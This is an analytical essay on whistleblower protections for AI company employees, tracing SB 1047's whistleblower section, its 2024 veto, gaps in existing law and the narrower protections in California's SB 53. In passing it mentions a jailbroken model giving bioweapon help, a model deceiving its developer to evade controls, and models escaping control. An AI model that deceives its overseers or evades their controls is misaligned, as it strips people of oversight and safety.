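# Whistleblower protections as common ground for AI legislation after the SB 1047 veto

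## What the law protected when SB 1047 was vetoed

Whistleblower protection laws bar employers from punishing people who report wrongdoing or danger through permitted channels. The United States has many of these laws, most of them specific to industries such as railroads, food processing and finance. Whether they suit companies that build advanced AI became a political question in California in 2024, during the fight over Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), State Senator Scott Wiener's bill on the safety of the largest AI models. The legislature passed the bill in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

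One section of SB 1047 would have protected AI company employees who report dangers. In 2025, Wiener's new California bill, SB 53, and a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, revived the idea. It drew support from both sides of the SB 1047 debate. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had backed SB 1047, and Dean Ball, who had opposed it, wrote an article together in favour of whistleblower protections. How much these supporters agreed on depends partly on what the 2024 section contained and partly on what protections employees already had.

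### The bill and the veto

The final text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models". These were initially models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million, along with costly modifications of such models. Before training one, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut it down completely, and write and follow a safety protocol. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm". The definition covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from crimes that a model commits with little human oversight. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the developer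 could not release the model. The bill also called for yearly outside audits, reports of safety incidents to the state Attorney General within 72 hours, and a new state Board of Frontier Models.

Axios reported in *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support. In the veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the threshold, arguing that a law aimed only at expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted a law better grounded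 in evidence and announced that he would work toward one with the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li and others.

Newsom's veto message doesn't mention the whistleblower section, even in its opening summary of the bill. This is only weak evidence that he approved of the section, because a California governor has to sign or veto a policy bill whole, so he had no need to separate the acceptable parts from the rest. The bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, responded in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). They described a bill about safety testing and mitigation, and neither they nor Wiener, whose statement they published, mentioned whistleblowers.

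The objection about model size hardly applies to the bill's whistleblower section. That section bound only developers of covered models and their contractors, but it protected reports about AI models of any size.

### What the whistleblower section contained

Under the main provisions of section 22607 of the bill, a developer, contractor or subcontractor could not prevent an employee from disclosing certain information to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, the state official who enforces employment law. It also could not retaliate against an employee who had disclosed such information to either official.

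The text protected a wide range of people. It covered ordinary employees without any condition about their duties, and it also covered corporate officers. It covered contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisors only if their work involved "assessing, managing, or addressing the risk of critical harm".

An employee could report information if they had "reasonable cause to believe" it indicated either that the developer had failed to comply with the bill's safety duties or that an AI model carried an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm, or of materially helping someone else cause it. The second ground applied "even if the employer is not out of compliance with any law". Only that clause had no equivalent in existing law.

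The section protected disclosures to only two outside recipients, the Attorney General and the Labor Commissioner. It did not protect an employee who went to a journalist, a member of Congress or an outside safety group. Either state office could publish a complaint or pass it to the governor if it judged that this served the public interest, but it had to remove confidential material first. For concerns inside the company, developers had to run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and share reports every quarter with officers and directors whom the reports did not implicate. The explicit ban on retaliation, however, covered only disclosures to the two state offices.

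The remedies were weaker than the prohibitions. An employee who suffered retaliation could ask a court for a temporary or preliminary injunction, but the section added no damages claim beyond those other laws already allowed. The Attorney General could sue for damages and for a civil penalty, borrowed from the existing Labor Code, of at most $10,000 per employee for each violation. By comparison, a safety violation that caused a death could cost a developer up to 10 percent of the price of the model's training compute, or up to $10 million for a model at the $100 million threshold. The $10,000 penalty applied only to a breach of the section "that would constitute a violation of the Labor Code", and the relevant Labor Code provision protects only reports of lawbreaking. On a plain reading, a company that fired someone for reporting a lawful danger would have risked a suit by the Attorney General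 but probably not the penalty.

Summaries of the section tended to blur these terms. In mid-August, before the final vote, The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) described a right to report any model "capable of causing critical harm", which is a much lower bar than unreasonable risk. *Governor Newsom Vetoes SB 1047, Rejecting AI Whistleblower Protections*, by the employment lawyer Jesse Broad-Cavanagh, described the protection too narrowly, adding two limits that were not in the operative text. It restricts the second kind of report to covered models, as the official digest at the front of the bill does, and tells employees to work out whether the conduct they are reporting is illegal.

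### Existing law and the gap

After SB 1047 was vetoed, whistleblowers at AI companies had to rely on older laws for protection. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the legal research group LawAI, describes a section of California's Labor Code as the most important of these, because most companies that develop frontier models (the most advanced ones) have their headquarters in the state.

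The California Labor Code's *Section 1102.5* (2024) gives strong protection to employees who report suspected violations of the law. It forbids employers to retaliate against an employee who takes information to any public agency, including the police, to a superior at work, or to a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem, which is a longer list of recipients than SB 1047 had. The employee may be mistaken, and reporting may be part of the job, but the section applies only if the employee has good reason to think that the report reveals a breach of a statute, rule or regulation. It also exempts action by employers against employees who breach the confidentiality of trade secrets. The section bans any "rule, regulation, or policy" against reporting but does not mention contracts. LawAI thinks that the same wording in a later bill would probably not cover an individual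 nondisclosure agreement, a contract in which an employee promises not to reveal company information. SB 1047 addressed such agreements more directly by naming "terms and conditions of employment".

Federal law adds little, because no general federal statute protects whistleblowers in private companies. Congress has legislated industry by industry and has passed no such statute for AI. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects people who report certain kinds of fraud, but as Broad-Cavanagh points out, it covers only publicly traded companies and their subsidiaries, which left out OpenAI. Judges have also developed a rule against firing someone for a reason that violates clear public policy. The rule varies by state, and a claim often depends on whether a statute forbids what the employer did, so employees can rarely predict how a court will rule.

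An employee who reveals trade secrets can face a lawsuit or even prosecution. Since 2016 the Defend Trade Secrets Act, in Title 18 of the U.S. Code, has offered immunity for disclosures made "in confidence" to a government official or an attorney "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law", and for disclosures in court filings under seal. So this immunity, too, depends on suspected lawbreaking. It protects only against liability under trade secret law and gives no remedy to an employee who loses a job.

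LawAI describes a hypothetical safety tester who finds that a model, after a little jailbreaking (prompting that gets around its safeguards), gives very effective help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The company releases the model anyway. The tester takes the results to the state government, and the company fires the tester. If no statute or regulation forbade the release, neither section 1102.5 nor any federal statute protects the tester, and a claim under judge-made law might fail. If the test results count as trade secrets, the federal immunity does not apply either, and the company may also be able to sue the tester.

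SB 1047 would have protected the same tester on two grounds. First, the tester could have reported the danger itself. Second, the bill would have prohibited releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so the release would have been illegal and the old Labor Code section would have covered the report too. Much of the gap in whistleblower law is therefore a gap in safety law. Helen Toner of Georgetown University made this point at a Senate hearing on 17 September 2024, in a remark quoted by Broad-Cavanagh, when she said that the need for whistleblower protections "goes hand in hand with other rules". After the veto, California did not have those other rules, so a new whistleblower law that covered only violations would not have protected the tester.

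Kokotajlo told The Markup that in 2022 Microsoft gave an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without the approval that OpenAI's internal safety procedures required. Breaking a company's own procedure is not in itself illegal. SB 1047 would have required developers to follow their safety protocols as written, and Kokotajlo believed it would have either prevented the incident or led an employee to report it promptly. That seems plausible for a model above the bill's size threshold, but it is one participant's guess about a law that never took effect.

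### How the gap became public in 2024

The issue drew public attention on 17 May 2024, when the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox on the agreement that OpenAI gave departing employees. Piper wrote that it forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, and that even acknowledging the agreement's existence violated it (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity (company shares they had already earned), which was likely worth millions of dollars.

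OpenAI retreated within days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in the documents, and that he had not known about it, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. By 23 May, the company had released most former employees from the promise not to criticise it and had said it would remove the language from its exit paperwork, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It kept the clause where the promise was mutual. OpenAI made these changes by choice, and the law that had allowed the contracts did not change.

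On 4 June, thirteen current and former AI company employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, extended the complaint about contracts to the law. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections fall short "because they focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them "are not yet regulated". Six of the thirteen signed anonymously. The signatories called on companies, rather than legislators, to end agreements that forbid criticism over risks, provide an anonymous route to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body, support a culture of open criticism, and not retaliate against people who go public after other routes have failed.

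That same month, the California Assembly's privacy committee recommended stronger whistleblower provisions for SB 1047. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the committee's chair, told The Markup that she had helped add them because insiders reported feeling muzzled by nondisclosure agreements. The resulting provisions matched the letter in covering dangers that broke no law, anonymous internal reporting and access to regulators. They included no right to warn the public and would not have let a departing OpenAI employee criticise the company in a newspaper, which the exit agreements had most obviously forbidden.

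At least some of the letter's signatories accepted that limit. On 22 August, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) urged Newsom and the legislature's leaders to pass SB 1047 in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, citing the exit agreements as an example of what happens without whistleblower protection. They also praised the bill for "only protecting disclosures to government officials", as part of a careful balance with companies' intellectual property. There is a decent argument for such a limit. LawAI warns that a law protecting every disclosure would let a company acquire a rival's secrets by hiring its staff, and that publishing details of a dangerous capability could help others reproduce it.

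Meta, Microsoft and Google, which opposed SB 1047, sent lawmakers long letters about the bill, but The Markup found that they had said little about its whistleblower provisions. When asked about whistleblower protections, OpenAI pointed to its own policy, which it said already protected employees' right to raise issues with any government agency.

In July, anonymous whistleblowers complained about OpenAI's exit agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets. *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, from the Associated Press, reports that they asked the commission to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage people from going to regulators. Grassley (2024), the Republican senator who introduced the federal bill the following year, wrote to OpenAI to ask whether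 it had removed the restrictive provisions and to request copies of the new agreements by 15 August.

The largest show of support from inside the industry came on 9 September, when around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta endorsed SB 1047. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) named signatories including Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner formerly at Google, and Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling very advanced AI. The signatories were backing the whole bill, including the parts their employers were fighting, and the passages Axios quoted concern severe risks, testing and "reasonable safeguards", so the letter is not clear evidence of support for whistleblower protection in particular.

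At the Senate hearing on 17 September, William Saunders, a co-author of the August letter, separated whistleblower protection from testing and oversight more clearly. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he wrote that senators who wanted insiders to talk about problems had to make it "safe and easy", with a clear point of contact and legal protection for employees. He then also asked for mandatory outside testing and an independent oversight body.

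## The argument that whistleblower protection was common ground

Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo had taken opposite sides on SB 1047, but on 15 October 2024, just over two weeks after the veto, they set out what they agreed on in Time's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development*. Ball was a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, and Kokotajlo ran the AI Futures Project, which makes forecasts about AI. They proposed four ways to show the public more of what AI companies were building, including whistleblower protection. They thought SB 1047's whistleblower section had ended up "reasonably close to the ideal" and suggested its latest wording as "the starting point for further discussion".

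Wiener later described whistleblower protection as one of the two least controversial pieces of SB 1047. This could mean that the bill's opponents liked the idea, that no organisation had formally opposed it, or that both sides would accept the same legal text. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, a trade group can support the idea but oppose every draft, and a bill can have no formal opposition because few people have read it yet.

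### Approval from opponents of SB 1047

Ball and Kokotajlo disagreed about regulation. In *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Ball said that almost any new rule is likely to worsen the problem it was meant to solve. He also thought that people overrated some AI risks, since institutions are slow to adopt new technology. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI after losing hope that it would handle very advanced AI responsibly. He had refused to sign its exit agreement, which put millions of dollars of his equity at risk, although OpenAI later let him keep it.

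Their article is good evidence that at least one serious critic of SB 1047 liked the idea of whistleblower protection. Since they pointed to particular wording, it also shows some agreement on a text. But part of the section protected reports that a company had broken SB 1047's own safety duties. Ball opposed the bill that created those duties, and without them that part has nothing to refer to. The other proposals in the Time article would have partly filled this gap. Companies would disclose major new capabilities, publish the goals and principles they train models to follow, and publish "safety cases" explaining why a model won't cause a catastrophe. However, Ball and Kokotajlo left open whether these should be legal requirements or voluntary commitments, and breaking a voluntary commitment is usually not illegal.

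Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, would be a more surprising ally. Brice (2024), in *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation*, called his campaign against SB 1047 "a winning crusade". Yet Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, named him alongside Ball as a libertarian-minded commentator who had "reacted favorably" to bills like SB 53. They don't quote Casado or say which provisions he liked, so this is second-hand evidence that he liked the general idea and hardly any evidence that he liked the wording. It is also little evidence of his firm's position. Andreessen Horowitz later helped fund a political committee that tried to weaken New York's AI safety bill, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

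Wiener explained the revival in Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener's *Scaling Laws* (2025), a podcast interview from October 2025, after SB 53 had become law. He said he had taken the two "least controversial" pieces of SB 1047, the whistleblower protections and a planned public computing cluster called CalCompute, and put them in a new bill. He would consider adding more once the Working Group, the expert panel Newsom had convened after the veto, published its report. So the choice was partly tactical, though he also wanted to cover conduct that was dangerous but legal.

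His statement at the time had a different emphasis. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025) records that he told legislators in April that innovation depends on bright people having resources and "the freedom to speak their minds", and that he accused the new federal administration of "shredding the guardrails" around AI. He did not mention controversy, but LawAI inferred from the text that he wanted to avoid it, describing the first version of SB 53 as drafted to "minimize controversy rather than to provide the most robust protection possible". That version protected reports of danger only above a very high threshold of deaths or damage. So when SB 1047's opponents welcomed SB 53, they were welcoming something different from the section Ball had praised in 2024.

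### Silence, then opposition

At first no organisation formally opposed SB 53. For the hearing on 8 April 2025, the Senate Judiciary Committee listed sixteen supporters and, under opposition, "None received". The bill then contained little besides the whistleblower protections and CalCompute, so the lack of opposition is some evidence that the whistleblower protections were common ground.

Wiener's experience with SB 1047 is a reason not to infer much from a lack of early opposition. He told Frazier and colleagues that in 2023 he had sent an outline of the bill to venture capitalists and senior technology people and heard almost nothing back. Some people who saw a later draft called it reasonable but later opposed it. The fight began about three months after he introduced the bill in early 2024.

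Something similar happened with SB 53, on a smaller scale. By 16 July, several trade groups had opposed the bill or asked for amendments, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Their positions alone don't show what they disliked, because Wiener had by then added requirements for companies to publish safety information. But San Francisco Public Press, which obtained an archive of letters to legislative committees, reports that opponents "strongly objected" to early drafts of the whistleblower protections.

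The most detailed objections available come from a joint letter by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. It appears in a later analysis with the same title, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), for a hearing on 11 September. The associations complained that SB 53 "unnecessarily re-writes California Whistleblower law for just one industry", although legislators had already narrowed the bill by then. But Anthropic wrote in support of the bill and listed "clear whistleblower protections" as one of its features. So by September it was no longer true that nobody had objected, though the industry was divided.

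### Do insiders see dangers first?

Supporters argue, roughly, that employees often learn about dangers before anyone else does, that existing law does not protect employees who report a danger if it is lawful, and that forbidding retaliation burdens companies little. They conclude that people can accept such a law without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is or how heavily to regulate it.

The claim about insiders is the least disputed. SB 53's sponsors told the Senate Judiciary Committee that researchers and engineers would probably be the first to know if a product posed a significant risk to public safety. The committee's staff added that most government bodies lack the expertise to evaluate these systems without inside information. The Working Group, quoted by San Francisco Public Press, credited insiders with "surfacing misconduct, identifying systemic risks, and fostering accountability".

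Governments could also learn about risks through safety tests before release, outside audits and mandatory incident reports. Bullock and Arnold reply that the United States had mostly not made these mandatory and seemed unlikely to do so soon. They also expect whistleblowers to matter even where regulators have strong powers, noting that the SEC has awarded them over $2.2 billion since 2012. The awards show that insiders know things a well-equipped regulator misses. They are weaker evidence for protections like SB 1047's, because the SEC pays people to come forward, while SB 1047 would only have tried to stop companies from punishing them.

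A harder problem is that an employee who sees a danger first may still misjudge it. The trade associations wrote that in research and development "there may be significant disagreement on what actions constitute risk". Government offices that lack expertise may also struggle to tell a good report from a bad one. LawAI's partial answer is to send reports to a designated office that already handles sensitive information about AI. It suggested the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, provided that the bureau kept its role in collecting reports from AI developers. A mistaken report to such an office would take up some staff time and perhaps lead to an awkward inquiry. That seems tolerable if mistakes are rare, but nobody in this debate estimated how often they would happen.

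### Does existing law leave a gap?

Bullock and Arnold think section 1102.5's limit to suspected lawbreaking matters especially for AI, because law tends to lag behind new technology. Their example is Napster, the file-sharing service founded in 1999. It wasn't clear at first whether Napster was legal, and by the time courts had decided, new services were using slightly different technology. Lower courts allowed some of those services until the Supreme Court reversed the rulings in 2005.

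They then imagine a variant of the fired safety tester's case, in which the danger is cyberattacks and the company also publicly misrepresents its test results. After a disaster, an enterprising prosecutor might find a charge that fits, but an employee deciding whether to report the problem beforehand couldn't count on that.

The sponsors also told the Senate Judiciary Committee that AI companies' agreements with staff often restrict nearly every disclosure that the law does not explicitly protect. A contract may well therefore forbid any disclosure that a whistleblower statute leaves out.

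The Working Group broadly agreed about the gap. In a passage of its final report quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the panel noted that many whistleblower laws focus on violations of the law. A company could release a model without following its own safety policy, create a clear risk, and still break no law. The panel wrote that policymakers "may consider" protecting a broader range of reports, perhaps drawing on "good faith" reporting in fields such as cybersecurity. San Francisco Public Press describes a firmer recommendation on who should be protected, which included contractors and third parties as well as all employees.

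The trade associations answered that current law already "covers whistleblowing activities associated with AI safety", but their two examples don't support this very well. One was a section of the Labor Code that, by their own description, protects workers who report unsafe working conditions or practices. It is hard to count a model that helps a stranger build a weapon as either of these. The other was the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which they described as covering reports of safety violations and dangers to the public, although it mainly concerns fraud at publicly traded companies.

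Their better argument was that legislators had tied protection to illegality on purpose, so that everyone could tell which reports were protected. This argument became stronger as SB 53 expanded. The September version banned materially false statements about catastrophic risk and required the largest developers to follow their published safety plans. A company that lied about such a risk would be breaking the law, so section 1102.5 would already protect an employee who reported the lie. But a company could still publish a weak plan, follow it and release a dangerous model without breaking any law, and an employee who reported that danger would need the new protection.

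### Is "danger" too subjective?

Under SB 53's September text, a report of lawful conduct had to concern a "specific and substantial danger" to the public arising from a catastrophic risk. The associations objected to the "inherently subjective nature of these terms" and asked for a bright line.

Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try* answers this kind of objection by pointing out that federal law has for decades protected government employees who report "substantial and specific" dangers, and that courts have not required an imminent catastrophe before such an employee may speak up. This shows that courts can apply the phrase, but not that it draws a clear line. The associations were right that reasonable people could apply it differently.

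Vague wording is a problem for employees too. LawAI argues that uncertainty about legal protection keeps employees from coming forward. Legislators could reduce the uncertainty by setting a minimum number of deaths or dollars in damage, as SB 53 did in its definition of catastrophic risk, but then employees would have to estimate the size of a disaster that hasn't happened. A good-faith test like the one the Working Group mentioned would be easier on employees because it protects those who make an honest mistake, but it would give companies even less of the certainty they wanted.

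The complaint about singling out one industry is weaker, at least on precedent, because Congress already protects whistleblowers in specific industries. Bullock and Arnold note that railroad workers already have protection when they report "hazardous safety or security conditions", and San Francisco Public Press found similar protections in aviation and the car industry. These laws also undercut Wiener's suggestion, reported by the same outlet, that SB 53 was the first law he knew of to cover unsafe but legal practices.

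If the worry is inconsistency between industries, a general law would be one solution. Illinois has one that, according to LawAI, protects any employee in the state who reports a substantial and specific danger in good faith. But this would not have satisfied the associations, who also wanted protection limited to reports of illegal conduct.

### How much would it cost companies?

Bullock and Arnold describe whistleblower protection as "minimally burdensome". A company can still release models and run its safety work as it likes, as long as it doesn't punish people for lawful reports. They had the federal bill in mind, and the description seems fair for that bill.

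The California bills required more. The first version of SB 53 kept SB 1047's requirement for an anonymous internal reporting process. The sponsors told the Senate Judiciary Committee that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft already had internal processes, so the extra work for those companies was probably modest. The bill would also have made some lawsuits harder for employers to win. Once an employee had shown that a protected report contributed to, say, a dismissal, the company would have needed "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A company might therefore hesitate to fire a poor performer who had recently filed a report. That is a real drawback, though it's hard to see how a ban on retaliation could work without causing some hesitation of this kind.

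Companies seem to have worried more about trade secrets. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored SB 53, told San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team on the harm insiders might do by revealing proprietary information. Gandhi acknowledged that if the law protected too many people, the number who might "take advantage of this in an unfair way" would go "really high".

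The usual response to concerns about trade secrets is to restrict who can receive the information, as SB 1047 did. The federal bill covers reports to government officials or inside the company. If companies remain worried, LawAI suggests protecting only reports to a single secure office or hotline. A rival couldn't easily steal secrets that way unless the office itself leaked them.

This reply works better against some versions of the objection than others. A contractor who reports confidentially to the Attorney General reveals no more than an employee who makes the same report, so concern about what a single report might reveal is a poor reason to exclude contractors. Gandhi's point about numbers is a somewhat better reason, since protecting more people creates more chances for misuse. But he also said that companies did not want to be "dragged in public or in private because of whistleblowers".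 A secure channel cannot remove that worry, because a report that exposes real wrongdoing should be uncomfortable for the company.

### Why people who disagree might still accept it

Ball and Kokotajlo's argument for transparency starts from shared uncertainty. Neither claimed to know how capable AI would become, and both thought that a handful of companies knew far more about it than the public did. In their Time article, they warned that this ignorance could lead the public either to back harmful "clueless laws" or to fail to act when action was needed. Someone who expects AI to be fairly harmless and someone who expects a catastrophe can therefore both want better information, each believing it will prove them right.

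LawAI makes a similar case, calling whistleblower laws "essentially an information-gathering authority". It points out that even SB 813, a California proposal to have private organisations regulate AI, would require those organisations to have a plan for whistleblower protections. The Working Group's membership is further evidence of the idea's broad appeal. Wiener told Frazier and colleagues that the group included two opponents of SB 1047 and one person more sympathetic to it.

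But information isn't neutral if you distrust the people who receive it. A report of a lawful danger may lead officials to investigate or legislators to propose new rules, which gives anyone who shares Ball's view that rules tend to backfire some reason to worry. Ball evidently thought the risk worth taking, but the trade associations' letter suggests that others in the industry did not, at least for lawful conduct.

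Supporters also wanted different things from the law. Someone like Ball could see it as an alternative to heavier regulation. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Ball and Kokotajlo for The Cognitive Revolution, welcomed their proposals but still thought the law should require some form of third-party testing. Bipartisan laws often pass with support from people who hope for opposite things to follow, but those differences make the agreement fragile once someone has to write the details.

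OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* notes that whistleblower protection generally has bipartisan support, but that legislators still have to decide which workers to protect, what they may disclose and to whom. Someone who worries only about catastrophes has little reason to protect reports of smaller dangers, and someone who worries about leaks will want to protect fewer people. Even the idea's natural supporters had reservations about the first text of SB 53. The AI Whistleblower Initiative subtitled its *Some Thoughts on SB 53* "A Step Forward, With Room for Improvement".

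## Who may report what under SB 53

No legislator voted against SB 53 until late August 2025. On 8 April the Senate Judiciary Committee put it on the consent calendar, a list of bills that a committee passes together without debate, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2025). The full Senate passed it 37–0 on 28 May, and the Assembly Judiciary Committee approved it 12–0 on 1 July, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

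On 8 July, Wiener added transparency duties based on the Working Group's report. The largest developers would have to publish a safety protocol, publish a report with each new model, and tell the Attorney General about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The first vote against the bill came in an Assembly committee on 29 August. The Assembly passed it 59–7 on 12 September, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 29–8 the next day. Only three senators had missed the May vote, so at least five of the eight who voted no had supported the earlier version. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

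The bill probably lost few of those votes because of its whistleblower section. The section covered fewer people in September than in May, so a senator who disliked it had more reason to vote no the first time. But trade groups did object to it.

### Why opposition grew

The July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) reprints letters from the bill's opponents, and most of their complaints concern the new duties. Chamber of Progress, a tech industry association, wrote that it opposed the bill "based on its recent amendments", but parts of its letter fit the older bill better. The association complained that the definition was still vague after "catastrophic risk" replaced "critical risk", leaving room for "subjective interpretation by whistleblowers or regulators". It also objected to a $100 million threshold in computing costs for "eligibility for protections".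 The July bill had no such threshold, but the spring version had used one to decide which companies the whistleblower section bound. So the association had probably disliked that section before Wiener added the transparency duties.

CalChamber and its allies devoted two paragraphs of a long letter to whistleblowers. They wanted more safeguards against abuse and worried that the section could cover anyone who worked on testing a model. They also objected to counting contractors as "employees", which they thought could cause disputes about workers' legal status. They suggested a new term, "covered person", that would include both employees and contractors, so contractors would still be protected.

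In September legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower section anyway. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed this among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". The new duties seem to explain most of the opposition, but the whistleblower section also faced pressure, and the legislature conceded more than CalChamber had publicly requested.

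It isn't clear who asked for the final wording. A spokesman for Wiener acknowledged to San Francisco Public Press that the senator had talked with TechNet before the vote, and said Anthropic had provided "technical assistance". Wiener said he couldn't remember the details of the late amendments, and his office declined to name the people and organisations involved.

### The amendments of 5 September

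The July text protected ordinary employees in any job and corporate officers. It also protected contractors, freelancers, unpaid advisors and board members whose work involved catastrophic risk. The 5 September amendments removed the outsiders and limited the new protection to covered employees, meaning those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". SB 1047 had used nearly the same phrase only to decide which contractors and advisors to protect, whereas SB 53 applies it to a company's own staff.

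These limits received little scrutiny. The Assembly Judiciary Committee, which has jurisdiction over the whistleblower provisions, voted on an older text, and LegiScan's history shows that the bill never returned there after 1 July. The privacy committee heard the bill again on 11 September. Its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said that the Assembly had substantially amended the bill since July, and she allowed two witnesses on each side, with two minutes each, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The committee's written analysis noted that contractors had been removed but left the merits of the section to the Judiciary Committee.

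The analysis also warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. It still listed The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers in the tech industry, and Oakland Privacy, a transparency group, as supporters. Both later criticised the final text to San Francisco Public Press. Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network called the narrower definition of a whistleblower "concerning". Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said legislators had "winnowed" the protections down to certain people and certain kinds of threat. The September list of supporters is therefore weak evidence that those groups agreed with what Newsom signed.

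Gandhi of Encode defended the result as a balance between protecting the public and protecting companies' trade secrets. Wiener told the September hearing that the bill was balanced and "light touch", and in November he said he had no plans to change it. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* offers another argument for the limit. Employees responsible for serious risks are probably the best placed to judge them, so their reports should be better informed. That is a reasonable argument for excluding the sales team, for example, but not for excluding contractors who test models for dangerous capabilities.

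Some changes broadened the section. The table compares the version the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) considered in April with the signed law, whose text dates from 5 September.

| | April 2025 | As signed |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Developers that had trained a model with at least $100 million of computing | Frontier developers |
| Persons | Employees, whatever their duties | Covered employees |
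| Reportable matters | A critical risk (over 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, through one of four routes); false or misleading statements about managing such a risk | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk (over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of a listed kind); a breach of SB 53 |
| Recipients | The Attorney General; federal authorities; a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem | The Attorney General; a federal authority; a superior; another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem |
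| Internal channel | Anonymous, at every developer in scope, for all employees | Anonymous, at large frontier developers, for covered employees |
| Burden of proof | Once an employee shows that a report contributed to the punishment, the company needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway | Same rule |
| Penalties | Court orders and attorney's fees; no new fine | Court orders and attorney's fees; an existing Labor Code fine of up to $10,000 per violation, according to LawAI |

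The signed law lowers the number of deaths needed for a critical risk, but it also restricts which cyberattacks count. Under the April version, any cyberattack could count towards a critical risk if it might do enough damage. Under the signed law, a cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". LawAI points out that this excludes any attack that a person directs, however large. The law also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity and from information that people could easily find elsewhere.

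The April version, like section 1102.5, covered only rules, regulations and policies that prevent reporting. According to its official digest, the signed law also forbids a developer to enter into a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. This addresses the nondisclosure agreements that caused the scandal at OpenAI, but only for covered employees' reports to the permitted recipients.

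### Does protection begin only after harm?

San Francisco Public Press says SB 53 mostly protects employees after harm has occurred. The outlet treats the law's four kinds of "critical safety incident" as the list of what employees may report. Three do require harm: theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that leads to injury or death, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a loss of control that injures or kills someone. The fourth, which does not, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

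But the law instead uses this list to determine which employees are covered and which incidents companies must report to the state. A covered employee who reports a danger needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of large-scale harm, so the harm need not have happened yet. LawAI reads the law this way, and the wording clearly supports it. When San Francisco Public Press asked Wiener whether protection applied before harm occurs, he replied, "I think it would be before or after," and he was right about warnings beforehand where the risk is catastrophic.

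Rosenberg objected that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" and would have to prove how much damage a risk could cause. The law requires only reasonable cause, which is much less than proof, and it protects an employee who makes a reasonable mistake. Her concern about prediction is still valid, since an employee may have to judge whether an accident would seriously injure 40 people or 60. LawAI notes that New York's whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person.

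San Francisco Public Press is more accurate about smaller dangers. SB 53 doesn't protect an employee who warns that a model might escape its developer's control and injure a few people, because the possible harm is too small. If the model does injure someone, the company must report the incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. An employee can then report the company if it doesn't.

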